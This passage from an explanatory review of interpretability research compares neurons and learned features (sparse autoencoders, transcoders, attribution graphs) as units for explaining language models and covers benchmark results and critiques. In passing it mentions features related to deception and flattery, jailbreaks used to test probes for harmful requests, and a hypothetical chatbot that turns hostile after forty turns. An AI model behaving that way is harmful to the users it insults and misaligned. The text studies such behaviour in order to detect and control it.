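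That score was 43% higher than the score for an ordinary model with the same prediction error, which implies that the ordinary model scored about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment supports the claim that architecture matters, and it suggests that neurons in some ordinary transformers remain hard to describe, at least for a model as weak as GPT-4o-mini.

#### The figures for large language models

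Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative signs of its activation. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. People do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on how many weak activations the researchers count. One neuron fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on other sea voyages and on steam engines. It has one role if only the strong activations count, and arguably three if all of them do. Cammarata says that the exact number depends on such thresholds and is only a rough indication. Comparing his 90% with OpenAI's 1.7% would also be misleading, because OpenAI counted neurons whose activations a description could predict well, while he counted poles that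 seemed to have a single role.

### Goodfire's measurements

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The team, which includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. They tested whether the neurons are sparse, whether each has few roles, and whether people can describe them well enough to predict what they do.

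#### How many activations matter

For each token, the researchers ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by the strength of their activation and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, its average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This makes neurons easier to describe, since a description of only the strong activations still covers most of a neuron's effect on the output.

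The result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The share of neurons kept fell as models grew, for example from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose in every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models.

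| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model is sparse in the sense that most of its neurons are dispensable on a given token. But describing each of the remaining neurons in ten words would take nearly three million words, far too many for a person to read.

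inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out one expert that is active on every token. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. When they ranked all the neurons together, it needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. They have not yet checked whether this applies to the model that Goodfire used.

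#### Modes

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's roles by its connections instead of by topic. Each time a neuron fires strongly, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They then cluster these small circuits and call each cluster a mode. Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few, and the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

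One neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado". This may be an offshoot like "do it yourself", since the two words share an ending, but a description that mentions only Colorado would still be incomplete. If a mode accounts for one in a thousand of a neuron's strong activations, a researcher who reads 50 at random has a 95% chance of missing it. This matters for predicting failures, because they are often rare too.

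Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, because a method that finds one dominant mode in most neurons might find one in anything. A random direction mixes many neurons. If its activations fell into equally clear modes, that clarity would come from the method, and it would be no reason to favor neurons as the unit of explanation.

#### Testing the descriptions

AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a plain-language description of it. The researchers then gave another model the description and three tasks.

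| Test | Task, using only the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell text on which the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron |
| Input synthesis | Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

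Detection is the easiest of these. For a neuron that fires on passages about Colorado, the explanation "text about the western United States" would separate those passages from random text nearly as well as "text about Colorado" would. An accuracy of 95% is also less useful when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires strongly on one passage in a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be correct.

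The simulation test is harder and more informative because it measures effects on the model. The researchers remove the neuron, substitute the activations predicted from its description, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. The score is the share of the most that any simulation could restore. If removing the neuron raised the loss by 10 units and a perfect simulation would remove 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean that the description removed about 5.8. That score leaves more than a quarter of the repairable effect unexplained, even among strong activations, where descriptions work best.

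Input synthesis tests the descriptions as predictions, and shows that they hold for text the researchers had not collected. An engineer could use the same method to activate a chosen neuron. But a description can identify what activates a neuron most strongly and still miss a second, weaker role.

A high score on such tests does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning either. *DUNE* (2026), a method that splits neurons into more specific subunits, gives three examples from layer 16 of the smallest Gemma 3 model. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and its description scored 0.64 on an automated test. Another responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scored 0.93. These examples may not be typical of larger models, because the model is very small and inneratom-ai found that small models spread their work over a larger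 share of their neurons.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

All of these studies have to decide whether the inputs that activate a neuron are related. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead study the neuron's output. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so they ask which concept it adds to the residual stream. They use this approach to answer three objections.

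The oldest objection to explaining models by single neurons is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about a password cracker and on another about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention the name. The neuron's activations are negative here, so it subtracts its output vector. A researcher who read the vector without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

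This is good evidence that the neuron's contribution is simple, though that is partly because the neuron has only one output vector. Knowing the neuron's output is more useful than knowing its inputs for changing a model's behaviour, but an engineer who wants to predict when the neuron will fire still needs to know that both hacking tools and the Gospels activate it.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This result weakens another objection, that neurons in different layers can't be compared because the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer. It also fits with the residual stream being a running sum that all layers share.

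The remaining objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. This supports using neurons to explain recall, but is less encouraging for anyone who wants to delete a fact by switching off one neuron. Arora and colleagues' experiment with state capitals is no exception, since changing that single neuron probably altered how the model interpreted the question without changing the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap test neurons on practical safety tasks.

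### From described neurons to explained behaviour

Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of attention and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three critics' views. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of the field.

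Potts's remark came before the technical companion, which tests part of the hunch. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with better descriptions. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they refer to different things. Even a complete list of neuron descriptions would leave out how the neurons combine. There are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons from 100, and a model could use such combinations to store far more facts than it has neurons. Cammarata acknowledged in the same report that how much combinations matter is still an open question and that his findings are not a full solution.

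Some combinations of neurons are small enough to study. Arora and colleagues showed that, at least for verb agreement, circuits made of neurons can be as compact as those made of learned features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of neurons that does not require specifying their function in advance. The researchers test each group much as others test a circuit for completeness and faithfulness, but they measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. In one case, six neurons, together with four that are always active, were enough to replace all the MLP neurons in six layers. The median KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, was only 0.053. The search left many prompts unexplained. Some may depend on computations that involve many neurons, and the method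 may have failed on others.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire texts, returns to the field's original aim of explaining harmful behaviour and, if possible, anticipating it before users discovered it, including in situations unlike the training data. Descriptions that work on a large sample of ordinary text do not yet meet that aim. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the dataset. The prompts that lead to a new kind of failure may well be missing from the dataset.

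In the case of the chatbot that turns hostile at its fortieth turn, a good atlas of neurons would let an engineer find the neurons that add insulting words, monitor them during conversations and switch them off, all without a second model. But the engineer could not predict from the descriptions alone which conversations would activate those neurons at turn forty. For that, somebody would have to trace what drives the neurons over many turns, or run the conversations and see.

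Goodfire also has a commercial interest in neurons being readable, because that would make it easier to argue for the interpretability products it sells. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or a partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want independent tests, which the open Qwen models make possible. Shone and Dunlap's results agree with Goodfire's on several points, and they come from a programme run by a company that has invested heavily in learned features. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure next by doing their own neuron labelling.

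## Learned features as a unit of explanation

Neurons are already part of the model, but researchers have to train a second model to get learned features. This extra step takes computing time and introduces errors. The main reason to accept these drawbacks is superposition, which would hide a model's concepts from anyone who looked only at single neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x from the model and computes one activation for each feature i in its dictionary:

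fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the features' directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts wᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds x. The second grows with the total activity of the features, and the constant λ sets how heavily that activity is penalized. Because the second term includes the length |dᵢ|, shrinking an activation and lengthening its direction to compensate does not reduce the loss.

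The earlier example of a layer with two activations and three concepts shows why both terms are necessary. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for each concept, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If only concept A is present, x = (1, 0). The feature activations (1, 0, 0) rebuild x perfectly, but so do (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), because A, B and C add to zero. We therefore can't tell from reconstruction alone which concepts are present. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 for the first set of activations and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature.

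The penalty also makes the reconstruction worse. Reducing A's activation from 1 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.2 to 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19, so training produces an activation that is too small. If A is present with a strength of only 0.08, the loss is lowest when its feature stays off, and the autoencoder misses the concept. A higher λ leaves fewer active features to read but loses more of the original vector. Some later designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, and JumpReLU removes activations below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged.

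### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Before settling on autoencoders, Anthropic tried to build models with readable neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up, using the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common inputs, A to D, each have a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

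Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic. This conflicts with Cammarata's more optimistic view. However, a model with one neuron for four inputs is an extreme case, and in Cammarata's experiments neurons became more specific as networks grew.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 in detail. It contained features much more specific than that neuron, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. The researchers left open whether a model is really composed of features or features are just a convenient description of it.

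Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Amplifying features changed the model's output in ways that matched the features' descriptions. The researchers also found features related to deception and flattery, but warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

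### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A list of active features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers also need to know how features in one layer affect those in later layers, and the nonlinear MLP layers between them make this hard to trace. A transcoder gets around the problem by replacing an MLP layer with a sparse approximation. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output m(x):

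loss = |m(x) − m̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

where m̂ is the decoder's output. Each transcoder feature adds its activation times its direction to the residual stream, and features in later layers read from that stream. If researchers hold the attention weights and the rescaling steps fixed at their values for one prompt, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j on the same token is

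fᵢ × (wⱼ · dᵢ)

apart from the rescaling factor. Contributions from other tokens also pass through the matrices of the attention heads. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and these contributions as arrows, from the tokens of the prompt to the model's answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppose that a feature promoting "Austin" receives 1.2 each from "Texas" and "capital", and has a bias of −1.5. Its activation is 0.9 when both are active and zero when only one is.

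The graph describes the transcoders, so researchers have to check it by intervening on the original model. Ablating the "Texas" features should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing them with another state's features should produce that state's capital. If these predictions hold, the graph is a causal explanation of the answer, with steps that people can follow. Researchers can also use the same method to compare prompts. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, points to a case in which the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. But a graph covers a single prompt, so an engineer who understood how the model answers the Dallas question would still have to find out which other questions it answers the same way.

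### What the dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations exactly, so x = x̂ + e, where x is the activations, x̂ is the reconstruction and e is an error that the features don't explain. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in e. When researchers steer with a feature, they usually add e back so that the reconstruction error doesn't alter the model's behaviour, but e remains unexplained.

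The reconstruction error would matter little if it were only noise. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in Gemma 2 9B by training two linear probes to recognise harmful requests, one on the original activations and the other on the autoencoder's reconstructions. The two probes were almost equally good on familiar kinds of prompt. On new kinds, the reconstruction probe's AUROC (here, the chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one) was 0.048 lower. The original probe was almost perfect, so the error must have contained information about harm that mattered most on new kinds of prompt.

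Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. In the dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training would reduce this share of unused features.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, such as a feature for dogs into features for different breeds. Both levels of detail can be real, so splitting is not necessarily a flaw. But it makes an explanation's brevity harder to judge, because the number of features in a circuit depends on the dictionary size researchers chose.

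Absorption is more harmful. In the example layer with concepts A, B and C, A and B might often occur together, giving the vector (0.5, 0.87). With λ = 0.2, rebuilding this vector from the features for A and B incurs a penalty of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A fourth feature that points directly at (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds it with a penalty of only 0.2. If the dictionary has room, training will therefore favour the combined feature, and the feature for A will stay off in those cases even though A is present. In the same way, a feature for hostility might fire on most hostile replies but stay off for sarcastic ones, because a feature for hostile sarcasm fires instead. An engineer who monitored only the general feature would miss the sarcastic replies, and nothing in the feature's description would reveal the gap.

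Smith and colleagues cite absorption as one reason to doubt that current autoencoders find a model's true concepts. But they report that Matryoshka autoencoders, which use a modified loss, substantially reduce absorption. It may therefore be a fault of particular training methods, although any penalty on activity encourages an autoencoder to combine concepts that often occur together.

### Different runs, different features

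Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites this work as a reason not to treat a dictionary as a complete list of a model's features.

The loss allows for such differences. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for bridges, and another has separate features for road and railway bridges that point in the same direction. Only one of these two features is active at a time, so both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and penalty. The random starting weights may then determine which dictionary the researchers get.

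Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so a dictionary can't be checked against one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead built artificial data from known features. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right units. The percentages may not apply to real models, because the artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that make recovery harder.

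Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, which is some evidence for the opposite view. Researchers could train several dictionaries and put more trust in the features that recur. But a recurring feature might reflect a pattern in the text and play little part in the model's computation, so they would still have to intervene on it to check.

### Descriptions that are too broad

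People who use features rely on descriptions of them, which language models usually write. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly because the scoring method mostly rewarded descriptions for covering the cases where the feature fires and hardly penalised them for covering cases where it doesn't. This problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

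Some published descriptions fail completely when researchers use them to predict what activates a feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database, described as instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that description did not activate it, but texts about the programming language Dart did. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

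Better tests can catch such mistakes. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looks for sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it. A description that covers both kinds of sentence is too broad. This objection is less serious than the others, since researchers can correct a description without training a new dictionary.

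### Do features help with detection?

If features are the model's concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should work well when data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, from identifying a person's sport to predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them.

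They asked whether these classifiers would help somebody who already had five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a feature-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the option slightly reduced average performance. Adding it also brought no meaningful improvement when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, feature-based classifiers did no better when some labels were wrong, and they did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

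A feature that appears to represent a concept can represent something narrower. A feature for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Tests in English alone would have given a researcher no reason to doubt the feature's description.

Kantamneni and colleagues also explain why some earlier results were more favourable to features. When they took each feature's highest activation across all tokens, features outperformed classifiers that used only the last token on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When they let the ordinary classifiers combine tokens too, the share fell to 8.7%.

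Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests because they expected features to have an advantage there, reasoning that a probe restricted to a few features would pick up fewer accidental patterns. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. Single features couldn't fit the training data, and probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

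Citing this result and similar findings by other groups, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. But the experiment can't show why features did worse. The autoencoder may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or the model may not represent it as a single concept, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no feature for it.

### Do features help with steering?

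Steering tests features more directly as causal explanations. If a feature represents baseball, then amplifying it should make the model write about baseball. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Another language model graded the steered replies from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

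3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply that ignores the concept therefore earns nothing, and neither does one that repeats "baseball" without answering the question.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
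| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature with the published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small number of added weights. Choosing features with labelled examples almost closed the gap in detection, which suggests that bad descriptions caused much of it. Even then, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, about as well as the features. Choosing features this way also didn't improve steering. The linear probe is an even clearer case of a direction that detects a concept well but hardly controls it.

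Wu and colleagues accept that the published descriptions, which often refer to single words, partly explain the poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen followed up by matching features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but was still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site and layer, and excluded features with little effect on the output. Their results therefore show that dictionaries contain some features that steer well, but not how common those features are.

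If readable features were also the ones that control behaviour, researchers could use readability as a guide to steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model described features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. The study compared the accuracy of these predictions with the autoencoders' steering scores on AxBench.

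The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. In a random pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one was better at steering about 65% of the time, versus 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and −0.22 among those with about 520 active features per token, although each of these groups had only 15 autoencoders. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% over the previous best selection method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. The study ranks whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether the clearer features within a single autoencoder steer better.

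### Explanation and discovery

The methods that beat features in these tests mostly need somebody to name a concept first, and often to collect examples of it. An autoencoder can suggest a concept that nobody had thought of. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones was for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's, because the ChatGPT samples ended with a full stop more often. They could reach the same conclusion by checking which tokens in other text most activated an ordinary probe, but the features' descriptions made the problem easier to notice.

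A feature used to form hypotheses can be valuable even if it is incomplete or badly described, because researchers then test those hypotheses by other means. Suppose a feature for quarrels becomes active several turns before a chatbot turns hostile. An engineer could then collect examples of quarrels and train a probe to monitor for them. To claim that the feature explains the hostility, the engineer would also have to show that it fires on other kinds of quarrels, that reducing it makes the replies friendlier, and that the unexplained error does not produce the same hostility without the feature.

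Some features may pass all of these tests, and researchers can check this for particular prompts with the interventions on attribution graphs. The steering results are a reason not to assume that a feature with a clear description will pass. The probing results are weaker evidence against features as explanations, because a linear probe may do better by using information that the model ignores. Failing to find a feature for a concept such as deception is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, since even the dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet was incomplete.

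## Neurons and learned features compared on the same tasks

One argument for learned features is that they give smaller circuits. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found in *RelP* that about 100 features accounted for most of the ability of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to match verbs to their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half of it. If this held in general, features would be a much better unit than neurons for explaining how a model does a task. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons did badly in such comparisons because of how researchers had measured them.

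### Verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues' verb-agreement task has four templates, each the beginning of a sentence that the model has to continue with the right form of a verb:

- "The parents", followed by "are"
- "The athlete that the managers", followed by "like"
- "The athlete that the managers like", followed by "does"
- "The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have"

Each sentence was paired with one that switched the subject between singular and plural, such as "The parents", followed by "are", and "The parent", followed by "is". For each kind of unit, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the right choice across 300 training pairs. They built circuits from the units that contributed most, then measured the circuits' faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs. A kind of unit does well on this test if a circuit with only a few of them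 is faithful and complete.

Earlier studies had measured neurons after the down projection, the matrix that turns an MLP layer's activations into its output, so their "neurons" were coordinates of that output. Each actual neuron affects thousands of these coordinates, and a circuit made of coordinates has to include most of them to preserve that neuron's effect. Measuring before the down projection gave the 100-fold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier, but circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller.

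The rest of the gap came from the way the researchers estimated contributions. The exact method is to replace a neuron's activation with its value from the partner sentence, run the model again and see how the logit difference changes. Doing this for every neuron at every token takes too long. A common shortcut is

contribution ≈ change in activation × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the activation. Slopes can mislead in a network that isn't linear. Llama's Swish function, for example, multiplies its input z by the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.218 at z = −1.28. The output there is −0.28, but the curve is flat at that point. The slope is zero, so earlier neurons that act through this gate get no credit for doing so.

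Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which averages the slope over ten points between the two sentences' activations. They then switched to RelP (relevance patching), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also developed at the same time. RelP freezes the factor at 0.218, so that becomes the slope, and multiplying it by z gives the actual output, −0.28. RelP also freezes attention weights and rescaling steps.

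RelP also corrects for double counting. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the residual stream. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but crediting each number with its value times its slope gives 2 × 3 to one and 3 × 2 to the other, or 12 in total. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against the exact method on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact values, compared with 0.006 for estimates from plain slopes.

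With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement, which closed the gap between neurons and features. The autoencoders had an advantage in this comparison because their circuits could include the unexplained reconstruction error as a unit. Neurons were also competitive in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

RelP can't be the whole reason for the change, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it on Pythia-70M and features still outperformed neurons. They followed the earlier set-up, so they probably measured neurons after the down projection. Pythia-70M is also more than 100 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and its neurons have no gates.

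Many of the neurons in Llama's circuit have recognisable roles. In the sentences about secretaries, middle-layer neurons at the subject respond to whether it is plural, and one of them fires on plural nouns in several languages. Late-layer neurons at the last noun prepare for the verb's form. But the circuit also needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. Arora and colleagues accept that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

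### From Dallas to Austin

Neurons can be compared with Anthropic's attribution graphs on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues traced 257 important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using the neurons' descriptions, they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, for "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", saying a capital and saying "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer.

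The explanation based on neurons in one company's model was nearly the same as the one based on features in another's. But the researchers already knew which six groups Anthropic had found, and they left out more than 200 of the traced neurons. The experiment shows that someone can find a known explanation among the neurons. It is weaker evidence that an analyst who didn't know what to expect would have found it.

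### Benchmarks that hardly separate the candidates

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared neurons and features on a wider range of tests. They used *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, and included the neurons of a model with random weights. These are some of the scores for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

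| Unit | Predicting activations from a description | Detecting concepts | Separating correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.104 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.041 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.045 |
| Neurons of a random model | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.004 |

Features score slightly higher than neurons on the first two tests, and neurons score slightly higher than a model that has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues found similarly small gaps when they constrained parts of an autoencoder to random values. Their random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. If random units do almost as well as trained ones, we can learn little about neurons or features from a near-tie between them. Features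 have a larger lead in separating correlated concepts, such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues found these scores highly unstable.

One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each unit most. The rater saw no clear pattern in 36 neurons, 35 autoencoder features and 23 transcoder features. Transcoders did better mainly because more of their features responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word. The result for neurons is much worse than Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, but Gemma 2 2B is a small model, and ten texts may be too few to recognise a neuron's role.

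### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer, so its features could be new units or copies of the layer's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looks for such copies in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

They compared vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A transcoder feature has one vector for reading from the stream, whereas a gated neuron has two. However, when a neuron's gate is large and positive, its activation is close to

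gate · up = ((up + gate)² − (up − gate)²) / 4

The activation is therefore strongly positive when the stream points along w_up + w_gate, and strongly negative when the stream points along w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single neuron.

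Two random vectors with thousands of coordinates would almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7. But a similarity of 0.7 still means an angle of about 45 degrees, so roughly half of the feature's squared length lies outside the neuron's direction. The paper's subtitle calls these features "neurons in disguise", which seems too strong for the ones near the threshold.

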